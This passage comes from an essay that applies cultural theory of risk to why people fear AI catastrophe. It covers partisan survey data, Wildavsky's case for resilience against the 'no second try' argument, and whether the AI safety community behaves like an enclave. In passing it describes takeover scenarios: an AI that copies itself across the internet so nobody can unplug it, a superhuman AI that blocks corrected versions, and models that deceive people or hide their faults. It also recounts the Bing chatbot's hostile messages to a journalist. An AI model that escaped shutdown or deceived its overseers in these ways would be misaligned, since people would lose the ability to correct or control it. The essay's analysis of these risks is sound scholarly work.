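Democrats and Republicans were less than two percentage points apart on risk. The difference between men (45.1%) and women (51.0%) was larger, and the gap between adults under 26 (57.4%) and those 65 or over (44.1%) was larger still. The parties disagreed more clearly about federal funding, but Republicans may have been objecting to public spending in general. The question about risk did not specify a danger, so Democrats and Republicans could have given similar answers while fearing different things. A Democrat might have been thinking of what large companies would do with AI, and a Republican of what AI would do to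 families or religion.

Eom and colleagues found that general trust in science divided people more than party did, but mainly over AI's benefits. Among those with the highest regard for science as a source of knowledge and guidance, 36.6% expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial, compared with 18.0% of those with the lowest regard. On risk, the figures were 48.4% and 52.9%. Among the scientists in Bao's study three years earlier, belief in science as the best way of understanding the world also went with higher expected benefits, but had no significant relationship with perceived risk. If enthusiasm for science raises hopes for AI without reducing fears, it is less surprising that some people who love technology fear AI.

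Party may also be too coarse a measure. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Egalitarians and individualists differ in a similar way in cultural theory, and this preference could divide people within each party. But it may not explain much, because it is so close to an opinion about AI, and becoming afraid of AI gives someone a new reason to favour precaution.

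Opinion about AI's economic effects is already more partisan. In a study published in Public Opinion Quarterly, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and who would lose from AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), an account of the study, reports that the answers fell into four sets of beliefs. Optimists expected AI to help workers do their jobs and to give consumers better and cheaper products. Pessimists expected companies to replace workers and consumers to suffer. The pessimists preferred policies that delay job losses, such as heavy regulation of businesses, while the optimists preferred retraining and education. Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs divided voters along existing party lines.

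The two surveys need not conflict. Political parties have long-standing positions on trade unions, regulation and free markets, which voters can apply to questions about AI and jobs. Parties have no such positions on whether a machine might escape human control. Borwein and colleagues argue in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the preprint of their study, that AI's future as a partisan issue depends on whom people expect to win and lose. If they are right, extinction is poorly suited to party politics because it has no winners for a party to represent. Measures to prevent it are better suited, since a slowdown would cost investors and AI companies money.

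Opinion can also appear to shift because different people are speaking. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million Twitter posts about ChatGPT from 117 countries in the two months after its release. The discussion became more critical mainly because critical people joined it later, and much less because early users changed their minds. People whose jobs involve programming or mathematics tended to post early and favourably, while people in writing jobs joined later and were more sceptical. If surveys begin to show a party divide over AI, researchers will have to check whether people changed their opinions or formed them for the first time.

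Rauchfleisch and colleagues expected posts from more individualist countries to appear earlier and be more positive. The posts did appear earlier, but they were more negative. This result is only loosely relevant to cultural theory, because it relies on national scores from a different theory of culture, and a country's average is weak evidence of which of its citizens are worried. Still, it adds to the evidence that individualism, however researchers define it, does not reliably produce enthusiasm for AI.

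### What the lack of a party divide means for the theories

Identity-protective cognition can work only if people can infer which side someone is on from a belief. If neither American party treats fear of AI as a sign of disloyalty, people can worry about it without losing social standing, and worldviews should have little effect. The near-identical answers of Democrats and Republicans in October 2025 are therefore compatible with Kahan's theory.

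They fit less well with the nanotechnology experiment, in which two balanced paragraphs were apparently enough to divide people with different worldviews. Americans had heard almost three years of public argument about AI after ChatGPT appeared, yet supporters of the two parties gave the same answers on its risks. Comparing parties may miss a division by worldview, since Kahan's scales separated people on climate change more sharply than party alone would predict. Or arguments may polarise people mainly when they come from recognisable opponents, as in the vaccine experiment, where the division shrank when the invented experts swapped sides. The second explanation fits AI fairly well so far. People who warn of AI catastrophe include company founders, academics and the employees who fund a campaign group with candidates in both parties, so a voter can't easily tell which side the warning comes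 from.

That defence does not work for Douglas and Wildavsky's original theory, which attributes egalitarian distrust to control by large organisations and an unfair split of risks and profits. Neither reason depends on what a political party says, and both applied to AI in 2021. So if the egalitarians in the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues really did favour AI, that counts against cultural theory more than against cultural cognition. A defender could reply that egalitarians had not yet noticed who controlled AI. Bao's data give this some support, because the liberal scientists, who knew the technology well, were the most worried about inequality and concentrated power. The students in the other survey also fit this reply, since egalitarian members of the public were more supportive of AI weapons but egalitarian students were less so.

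If AI risk is now acquiring a partisan meaning, cultural cognition makes more specific predictions. People with different worldviews should disagree more about AI risk each year. The gap should grow first among those who follow politics closely and be widest among people who are good with numbers and scientific evidence, as it was on climate change. The theory doesn't predict which side will end up more afraid, because that depends on how people come to understand the danger. An AI that kills people through a company's greed offends egalitarians, while one that a government uses to watch everybody offends individualists.

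This explanation also risks circularity, because a defender could explain every weak correlation by saying that the issue is not yet polarised, and every strong one by saying that it now is. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure worldviews and beliefs about AI in the same people repeatedly, and say in advance what should change. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found few good studies that track opinion over time and too little use of validated scales. Their review draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, but researchers have mostly written their own questions, which makes the answers hard to compare.

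None of the studies described here included both a worldview scale and a question about human extinction. The survey of language researchers included a question about catastrophe but none about values, while O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about values but not catastrophe. Bao's sample came closest to the population this report covers, and it was several times larger than the roughly 350 people needed to detect a weak effect among researchers who are all fairly individualist. Adding Kahan's twelve short items and one question on extinction to a survey of that size would be an inexpensive way to test whether worldview predicts fear of extinction in this group.

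Such a survey would also have to allow for researchers caring more about their colleagues' opinion than about their party's. Most voters may not treat a person's view of AI catastrophe as a sign of loyalty, but researchers may do so in a laboratory where half the staff think the other half are deluded. In that case, identity-protective cognition could already divide researchers while Democrats and Republicans still agree, and a researcher's views on taxes or gun ownership would be a poor guide to their view of AI catastrophe.

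## Can an individualist make an exception for one technology?

A survey that found strong individualists among the people most afraid of AI catastrophe would count against cultural theory only if their fear clashed with individualism, and it may not. Wildavsky's defence of risk-taking in *Searching for Safety* (1988) assumes that people survive their mistakes and learn from them. An individualist who thinks nobody would survive a mistake with superhuman AI could accept most of the book and still want to stop the technology.

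### Safety through trial and error

Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting harm and preventing it, usually through a central authority, as when a government forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience means coping with harm once it appears and recovering from it. In the book's chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he gives the example of a drug industry inventive enough to produce new medicines for new diseases.

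Wildavsky preferred resilience because people can seldom predict what will go wrong. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay (Short 1990), sets out the reasoning. The same thing often both harms and protects people, so a ban that prevents the harm also removes the protection. A regulator who demands proof of safety before any trial, a policy Wildavsky called "trial without error", blocks the trials that could supply the proof. Wildavsky therefore wanted decisions to depend on net benefit instead of the absence of harm.

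He also held to the rule of sacrifice, the principle that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When one firm goes bankrupt or one design breaks, other firms learn from it. He favored markets because they divide a large unknown danger into many small trials by separate people.

Wildavsky's main evidence was that people live longer in rich countries, even though those countries use more industrial chemicals and nuclear power. In their encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that wealth, knowledge and organisation help people cope even with dangers nobody foresaw. Short replied that anticipation deserves some of the credit, since people might never have discovered many hazards if governments had not monitored public health. He also warned that damage to the biosphere might be close to irreversible.

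### When Wildavsky accepted precaution

Wildavsky thought anticipation was the better strategy only if people knew what would happen, when, how and how much, and acted on that knowledge. If they could predict a change or knew what to do about it, but not both, he still leaned towards resilience, because preventive measures might do more harm than good.

AI catastrophe does not meet these conditions. Concerned researchers disagree about when and how it might happen, and nobody has a proven way to control a superhuman AI. By the 1988 standard, this ignorance is a reason to build the technology and respond to problems as they appear.

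Ten years earlier, Wildavsky had used a standard based on how permanent the harm is rather than how well people can foresee it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. In that case, they wrote, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". They also warned that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, so a society that tries to prevent them all may use up its resources on evils that never happen.

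The two standards conflict over a danger that is both unpredictable and final. The earlier standard seems the better guide to such a danger, because resilience helps only those who survive. It also agrees with the rule of sacrifice, which lets parts fail so that the whole can survive, and so does not support a trial that puts the whole at risk. Short noted a similar limit, that backups protect a system only if they do not all fail together.

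### The no-second-try argument

An individualist can therefore argue that new technology usually deserves tolerance because people can correct its errors, but that superhuman AI does not, because its first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it. This argument does not require distrust of markets, a wish for equality or a belief that nature is generally fragile.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the book's website, lists technologies they publicly champion, including nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They would let customers who understand the danger risk their own lives on a mad invention. They also accept some harm to bystanders. Burning coal gave many Londoners lung cancer, but they think industrialisation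 left the world better off, a judgement of net benefit much like Wildavsky's. They treat AI differently because of what they call "scope", since its builders are gambling with the entire species.

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains why, according to the book, there is no second chance. Engineers can test their safety methods only before AI becomes able to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work afterwards, on the first attempt. Adler's example of a fatal failure is an AI that copies itself across the internet like a virus, after which nobody can unplug it.

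Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), begins with the Viking 1 lander, whose battery started to fail after six years on Mars. Engineers could fix the lander only by sending it new software. In 1982, an update meant to help the battery overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna. The engineers knew what they had done wrong but could no longer send a correction.

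Other supporters of technology make a broader exception. Buterin, as the opening section described, thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technology. But Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) treats superintelligence, like genetic engineering and nanotechnology, as one case of a recurring problem, in which deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. His talk *Which Future?* (2026) opens with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Expert physicists had badly misjudged a full-scale test, but humanity survived and could correct the calculation. An exception for every technology that powerful is less arbitrary than one for AI alone.

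Even Wildavsky's criterion of net benefit may favour caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying superhuman AI by ten years would lower the chance of extinction by five percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lose more lives than it saved only if AI arriving without the delay would prevent more than two thirds of all deaths in that decade. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by only half a point, it would lose more lives than it saved if AI would prevent more than a fifteenth of those deaths.

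### Will there be only one chance?

Most critics attack the claim that the first serious failure would be final. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, is worried about superintelligence herself, but in *More Was Possible* (2025) she objects that this claim depends on a sudden leap in ability. She argues that if AI improves continuously, however fast, today's systems have enough in common with later ones for engineers to learn from them, and people will get several chances. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

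Gradual progress gives engineers more failures to study, but there may still be a point at which AI systems first become able to win a conflict with humanity. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) links the idea of a single try to that point, "if there is one". The important question is then how much people can learn before they reach it.

A comment on *Irretrievability* lists the hopeful answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He accepted that people can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts that they will learn enough. One of his examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that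 France built after the First World War. The French had learned a great deal from that war, but in 1940 the German army went round the line, and France did not get another attempt.

Another comment on the post frames the problem as whether people can notice and correct a system's failure faster than the system goes wrong. This makes the disagreement easier to study, because researchers can measure both speeds in existing systems. It also suggests that people might create second chances by learning to read what is happening inside an AI model, which may let them catch an otherwise fatal failure early enough to recover from it.

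The best-known early failure was easy to recover from. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, urged a journalist to leave his wife and produced angry, jealous messages when he refused. By September 2025, according to Collier, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week and open hostility like this was extremely rare. Developers had seen a fault and largely fixed it, as Wildavsky would have expected. But Collier agrees that methods that worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on more capable and independent ones.

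A long record of correctable failures cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides expect such a record and a failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. It would be more informative to know whether a fix for one generation of models still works on the next, and whether faults take longer to find as models get better at hiding them.

Optimists and pessimists about AI extinction risk seem to disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made between 2018 and March 2026, then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about what is desirable.

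One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent sceptic, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and people's own AI assistants to block hostile systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He is in effect defending resilience, with many competing systems and quick countermeasures. Yampolskiy in effect denies that resilience applies, because he thinks people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from extinction.

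This finding is weaker evidence against cultural theory than it looks. Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave, not how they came to believe them. According to cultural theory, values appear as beliefs about facts, and an individualist's confidence that things will recover is a belief about cause and effect.

### Every alarmed movement says its danger is different

Opponents of nuclear power and pesticides also warned of irreversible harm, so an individualist may wonder why the warning about AI deserves an exception when those did not. Wildavsky was used to such warnings. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within days, Wildavsky denied that the accident had refuted him in a letter to American Scientist, *Trial Without Error* (1979). He thought it unlikely that so many different risks had grown so quickly at once, and concluded that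 the cause of the alarm lay more in people than in the world.

That reasoning works well against someone who has become afraid of everything, but much less well against someone who welcomes nuclear reactors and fears only AI.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post rephrased the objection, asking whether people would get more than one chance to prevent any threat of extinction. The best reply defined a critical try as one that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. People might have time to try twice to deflect an asteroid before it hit Earth, and engineers can build a safer reactor after an accident. A superhuman AI, however, might stop anyone from launching a corrected version.

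This definition excludes most of the dangers that frightened earlier movements, so an individualist who applies it is doing more than declaring AI special. Whether AI meets it still depends on how powerful AI will become, which is the point in dispute. Probability also matters, because an individualist who made an exception for every imaginable catastrophe would have given up trial and error, as Wildavsky and Weiner's warning implies. It would be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but the typical AI researcher's estimate is far higher.

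### What the exception would cost cultural theory

A defender of cultural theory could use this exception to explain away every worried individualist, but two facts make it less of an excuse. Wildavsky and Weiner described unrecoverable errors decades before the present debate about AI, so they didn't devise this standard to explain fear of AI. The theory already allows individualists to fear some large disasters. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, individualists greatly fear war because it stops trade and leads to conscription. An AI that took control of the world would end free exchange far more completely.

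The exception makes fear of AI compatible with individualism, but it doesn't explain why one individualist is afraid and another is not. A sceptic about AI catastrophe can accept Wildavsky and Weiner's standard and reply that people will be able to correct AI's errors.

Making an exception for AI also weakens the theory's claim that individualists trust the world to recover. Someone who thinks the world is robust enough for coal and nuclear reactors but not for AI is judging each hazard separately. A defender of the theory might plausibly reply that views of nature guide people only until they have studied a particular danger, but the theory would then be least useful for explaining what experts fear.

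Cultural theory gives some support to the worried individualist. Thompson suggested in 1980 that entrepreneurs seldom believe in dangers that do not exist, because such beliefs usually protect a group's boundary and entrepreneurs have no group boundary to protect. If Thompson was right, an individualist's fear is better evidence of a real danger than the same fear in an enclave. This would apply to the concerned technologists only if they do not belong to an enclave themselves.

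### The theory of surprise

In *Cultural Theory*, Thompson, Ellis and Wildavsky used Thompson's idea of surprise to explain why people abandon an outlook. An event surprises only people whose picture of the world had ruled it out. If the world is fragile, individualists may prosper for years before a collapse surprises them.

A single setback rarely changes anyone's mind, since people can blame it on bad luck or meddling officials. But as setbacks accumulate, people find their old outlook harder to live by and move to another of the types. A trader ruined by a crash might become a fatalist or start to support strict regulation by experts.

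Fear of AI fits this account poorly because the collapse that should convert individualists has not happened. The concerned technologists are mostly reacting to a forecast. Collier recounts that Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence and soon came to fear it. No disaster prompted the change, since no AI of the time could have done serious harm. Collier also complains that Yudkowsky's conclusions have hardly changed since 2008, although modern AI works very differently from the systems he imagined then. If she is right, surprises change his mind unusually little.

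A surprised individualist should also change their mind about more than AI. Someone who now sees the world as fragile should be warier of nuclear reactors and less confident that industry does more good than harm. Yudkowsky and Soares still praise nuclear energy and industrialisation, so they seem to have kept their general outlook.

The theory may fit other people better, such as a researcher who built AI for ten years without worrying and then became alarmed by what it could do. To test this, someone would have to record researchers' outlooks before and after they became concerned, because people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think.

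### A test using reactors and modified crops

If the exception is real, AI researchers who fear catastrophe should be as relaxed about nuclear power and genetically modified crops as their sceptical colleagues. If they are egalitarians, or simply afraid of technology, they should be more worried than those colleagues about all three technologies. A survey could ask both groups about these technologies, and surveying the same people again later would show whether fear of AI had spread to other technologies, as the theory of surprise implies.

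The surveys of AI researchers described so far do not report views on reactors or crops alongside fear of catastrophe, so the evidence is mainly what a few authors say about themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares meet the test on nuclear power but do not mention crops. They were responding to the charge of being anti-technology, which gave them a reason to emphasize the technologies they like. Two authors are also too few to represent a whole field.

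Someone worried about irreversible errors could consistently accept nuclear reactors but hesitate over genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but operators elsewhere can shut down similar plants and engineers can change the design. Modified crops reproduce and can spread their genes to other plants, so mistakes with them may be harder to reverse. Even so, Short, who criticised much of *Searching for Safety*, agreed with Wildavsky that resilience was the right approach to biotechnology.

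Adding a question about engineered viruses would make the test more precise. Nobody could take back a virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects once it is released, so anyone who fears AI because its failures would be irreversible should fear such a virus too. A researcher who was calm about reactors, crops and engineered viruses but terrified of AI would need some other reason for treating AI differently.

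## Do close-knit groups produce the concern?

A person can hold individualist opinions and still live like a member of a sect. Someone might want low taxes and few regulations, yet share a house with colleagues, publish on a forum that those colleagues run and live on a grant from a friend of theirs. Douglas and Rayner cared more about how people live together than about their survey answers, and on their reading of cultural theory this person is high on group. If the researchers who fear AI catastrophe live in enclaves, the theory predicts their fear almost regardless of their politics.

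### Why volunteers might need a catastrophe

A voluntary group of equals lacks the pay that holds a company's staff and the rank and punishment that hold an army's soldiers, and it shrinks if it expels troublemakers. According to Tansey and O'Riordan, such groups can stay together by promising their members a wonderful future or by pointing to a danger outside.

A large danger holds the group together better than a small one. A dirty river matters mainly to the people who live beside it, and the campaign ends when it is cleaned up, while a campaign against damage to the whole planet concerns everyone and can continue indefinitely. A hidden danger also helps because only members can see it, and years without a disaster don't prove them wrong. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote that each member of a sect needs the others to agree on "an image of threatening evil on a cosmic scale", a line that Hacking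 quoted in his review for The New York Review of Books. Arguments inside the group become contests between good and evil because no one has the authority to judge subtler disputes.

The book compares two religious communities with the same Anabaptist roots. The Amish of Pennsylvania have no ranks, choose their leaders by lot and refuse radios and rubber tyres. When land ran short, they split angrily into strict and relaxed factions. The Hutterites of South Dakota and Alberta give every member a status, buy the best equipment and send the sick to the best clinics. When one of their communities reaches 150 people, it divides in two and draws lots to decide which half must leave. The comparison suggests that organisation affects how much of the outside world people reject, though it covers only two cases.

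*Risk and Culture* and the later lecture by Douglas suggest what an observer should look for in an enclave:

- People join freely, there are few ranks, and leaders have little power to command.
- A strong boundary separates members from outsiders, whom leaders describe as corrupt or evil.
- Leaders worry about defection, and disputes end in splits.
- Members keep trying to recruit.
- The group stays in permanent opposition and has no wish to govern.
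- Members expect global and irreversible damage.

The theory is supposed to explain why worried AI researchers expect global damage, so that expectation cannot also be evidence that they form an enclave. The evidence has to come from the other signs of an enclave.

### How the communities grew

In the 1990s, the Extropians' mailing list brought together people who hoped that technology would abolish ageing and carry humanity into space. They were already a fairly close group with their own vocabulary, but their published principles included optimism. Yudkowsky, who had taken part in those discussions, started another list, SL4, in 2001. The name stood for "shock level four", the highest level on a scale that ranked how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Much of the early discussion of how to make a superhuman AI safe took place there.

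In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an essay defining an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter criticizing the essay, lists the sudden endings Bostrom considered, starting with the one he thought most probable. Superintelligence came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. A group that needed a cosmic danger could therefore have picked another from the same list. The enclave argument may explain why people wanted a danger of that size, but it doesn't explain why they chose AI.

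LessWrong opened in 2009, and effective altruism formed over the next few years. The AI professor David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics still regarded the subject as "very fringe". The field gained money and respectability later. By late 2025, its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in under two years. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

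*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of how these groups fit together. Ahmed and colleagues looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share both values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate it with an imaginary student who joins a university society, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while spending evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Such a person works for a company with managers and ranks, but gets much of what they believe about AI from a group with members in many companies.

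Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe only this community, so their study can't show whether people who worry about AI catastrophe are more closely tied to one another than climate scientists or string theorists are.

### A strong boundary

The boundary with outsiders is the sign that fits best. Millard's *An Enclave Culture* says that fundamentalist movements often give their members separate schools and media to keep them away from a world they see as corrupt. People in AI safety have also built parallel institutions, so a young researcher can train, find funding and publish without entering a university. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only after they have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish at ordinary conferences, one common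 answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Transformer reports that nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends or partners who work in the same office or at one of the companies building AI, and that some researchers live and socialise only with one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on Ahmed and colleagues, warns that relying heavily on trust and reputation could leave the field with a single way of thinking. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them.

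Groups can also close themselves off to save time or effort, without believing that the outside world is wicked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Another researcher, Alex Altair, finds it much easier to hire someone he knows than to vet a stranger. Academics also did some of the excluding. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

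Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics by counting who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics here means research on present harms such as biased software, and some of the best-known critics of the catastrophe argument work in it. Of the collaborations involving a safety specialist, 73.5% were with another safety specialist. For ethics specialists the figure was 68.2%.

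The two fields are almost equally inward-looking, yet many people in one think the other is worrying about the wrong thing. If close ties alone produced fear of extinction, ethics researchers should be nearly as afraid of it. The ties may instead preserve whatever a group already believes. The figures are a weaker measure of worry than they seem, because the study sorted papers by keywords such as "reward hacking", and many people write about reward hacking without expecting a catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller also did not compare the split with the ordinary distance between two specialities.

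### Rank and money

The AI safety field no longer fits the theory that enclaves need fear to keep their members because they have nothing else to offer. The early mailing lists roughly fit it, since they offered no salaries or careers. The median member of OpenAI's technical staff now earns about five times as much as a doctoral student in computer science, and safety researchers at the leading companies receive similar pay. MATS rejects nearly as large a share of its applicants as Harvard does, and an organisation that so many people want to join does not have to frighten its members into staying.

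A few funders also have a power that leaders of an enclave lack, because they decide which projects survive, though they cannot order anyone to believe anything. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a critique that members of effective altruism posted on the movement's forum, calls the movement "homogenous, hierarchical, and insular". They add that they would like to develop their points further if they could still pay the rent. Homogeneity and insularity fit the enclave argument, but hierarchy does not. If the description is right, effective altruism is partly a hierarchist organisation, and cultural theory would predict that its members want experts in charge of AI more than they want to renounce it.

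Recruitment fits the theory better. Douglas and Wildavsky expected sects to keep expanding, as Hacking noted with some impatience at the reasoning. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on LessWrong, jokes about a "pyramid scheme argument" in which each newcomer does most good by recruiting others, and points out that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025) describes the number of people in the field as growing exponentially. But anyone who believes a problem is urgent and short of workers will try to recruit, whether or not their group is in danger of falling apart.

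### Dissent and defection

In 2010 a LessWrong user argued that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had psychologically harmed some readers, and banned the topic. This episode looks the most like the taboos in Douglas's early work, because a moderator treated an idea as something that could contaminate people. The ban mainly made the idea famous. It applied to an odd thought experiment, while scepticism about AI catastrophe remained an acceptable subject.

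Some members have even funded criticism of their own views. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. The fund itself judged whether an analysis had changed its estimate, and it closed within months when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt. Still, a closed community such as the Amish seems unlikely to offer a prize for arguments against its own beliefs. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on the field's insularity.

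Departures cause more trouble in these groups than arguments do. After some people left a forecasting organisation for work that would speed up AI, the forum member casebash called it a "massive burning of the commons" in *casebash's Shortform*. In the same comment, casebash defends hiring people who are less worried about AI, because their views help to correct bias, but says that this works only if they don't use what they learn to profit from the AI boom, and that profiting in this way badly damages trust.

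That is close to the fear of defection that Douglas described, except that an enclave is harmed by the departure itself, while this complaint was about what the former colleagues went on to do. A company whose engineer left for a competitor might have said something similar.

The field has had splits too. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company's direction left to found Anthropic. It became a large business with managers, investors and a payroll, although an observer could call the departure a schism.

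### Working for the other side

The theory fits worst on where the danger comes from. In Douglas's 1970 version, as EBSCO's *Natural Symbols by Mary Douglas* summarises it, small, close groups without ranks see the universe as a war between good and evil, in which evil enters through contamination from outside. The danger of AI does not come from outside the community in this sense. Many of the people who fear AI work alongside those building it or are building it themselves, sometimes in order to do so more carefully.

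Most of the scenarios also feature people who delegate too much rather than a villain. Some campaigners do call the companies reckless or worse, which brings them closer to the pattern of a sect in *Risk and Culture*. But the book described sects as a permanent opposition with no intention of governing, while people in AI safety look for jobs in government and in the companies they criticise.

A defender of the theory could point to the Israeli religious communities that forced Douglas to revise her account. They were friendly with the society around them and took its money, so it seems a group can be an enclave without condemning outsiders. But this defense gives up the prediction that enclaves condemn outsiders, which was part of what made the label useful.

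The signs therefore fit the mailing lists of about 2001 fairly well and the paid profession of 2026 rather badly. If the need to hold volunteers together had produced the concern, the concern should have weakened once salaries and careers could keep people involved, but it has spread. The belief could plausibly have outlived the conditions that produced it, but then something else now sustains it.

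### People who reached the fear by other routes

Some people feared that machines could escape human control before close-knit groups had formed around the concern. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and that people might be too slow to stop them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the culture of today's AI safety research to cybernetics and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. Yudkowsky also feared superintelligence before LessWrong or effective altruism existed.

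This objection is weaker than it looks, because Douglas and Wildavsky were explaining which fears last and spread. Many people have had alarming ideas that nobody took up. A close-knit group may have sustained the fear of AI catastrophe through the decades when computers could barely recognise everyday objects in images.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder to explain this way. They spent their careers in ordinary computer science, helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and became publicly alarmed in 2023. The older community may well have supplied the ideas, since they had read or heard its arguments. But they did not depend on it, because they already had standing, income and colleagues elsewhere, and they risked some ridicule by speaking up. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, remained sceptical.

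The AI Impacts surveys also found concern among researchers who are not famous. In the 2023 wave, more than a third of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a one in ten chance, however the question was worded. They were drawn from mainstream conferences that many in the safety community avoid, so most can't be members of an enclave in any useful sense. The theory might still explain why some people inside the community give much higher probabilities.

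Leaders of companies with ranks and managers also express the fear. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A defender of the theory can reply that the companies hired many people from the safety community, who brought the concern with them. That may be true of Anthropic, but it would mean the belief has survived in the kind of organisation that, according to the theory, shouldn't need it.

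People who want AI to develop as fast as possible show some of the same signs. Some add "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, to their names online. The investor Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto of 2023 has a section on "the enemy", which includes the idea of existential risk. Both these enthusiasts and the Extropians resemble the groups that Tansey and O'Riordan describe as sustained by the promise of a wonderful future. The theory fits them easily, but only because under it either hope or fear can sustain a close-knit group, so it doesn't explain why one group of technology enthusiasts chose fear.

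A better test would ask all MATS applicants for their estimate of the risk, then ask them again two years later. MATS rejects many applicants who are nearly as good as those it accepts. If joining the community produces concern, applicants who were narrowly accepted should have become more worried than those who were narrowly rejected. Because the training also teaches the arguments for AI risk, the comparison would need another group who studied the same material alone. Without such evidence, researchers can't separate the community's effect on concern from the tendency of worried people to join.

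### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if the enclave argument were right, and people feared AI catastrophe because their friends did, that would not show that AI is safe. Tansey and O'Riordan stress that enclaves choose among real dangers. Douglas herself described David Bloor's study of mathematics departments in nineteenth-century Germany, which found that a department's organisation affected how its members dealt with a famous anomaly about solid shapes with flat faces. The anomaly existed no matter who looked at it, and mathematicians had to resolve it with a proof.

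Why someone holds a belief affects how much others should learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person estimates the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% from other evidence, and a group of researchers announces that it is worried. If the group would be three times as likely to worry when the danger is real as when it is not, the estimate should rise to 25%. If friendship and loyalty would have made the group worry in either case, the announcement is uninformative and the estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall, because the researchers' motives are not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

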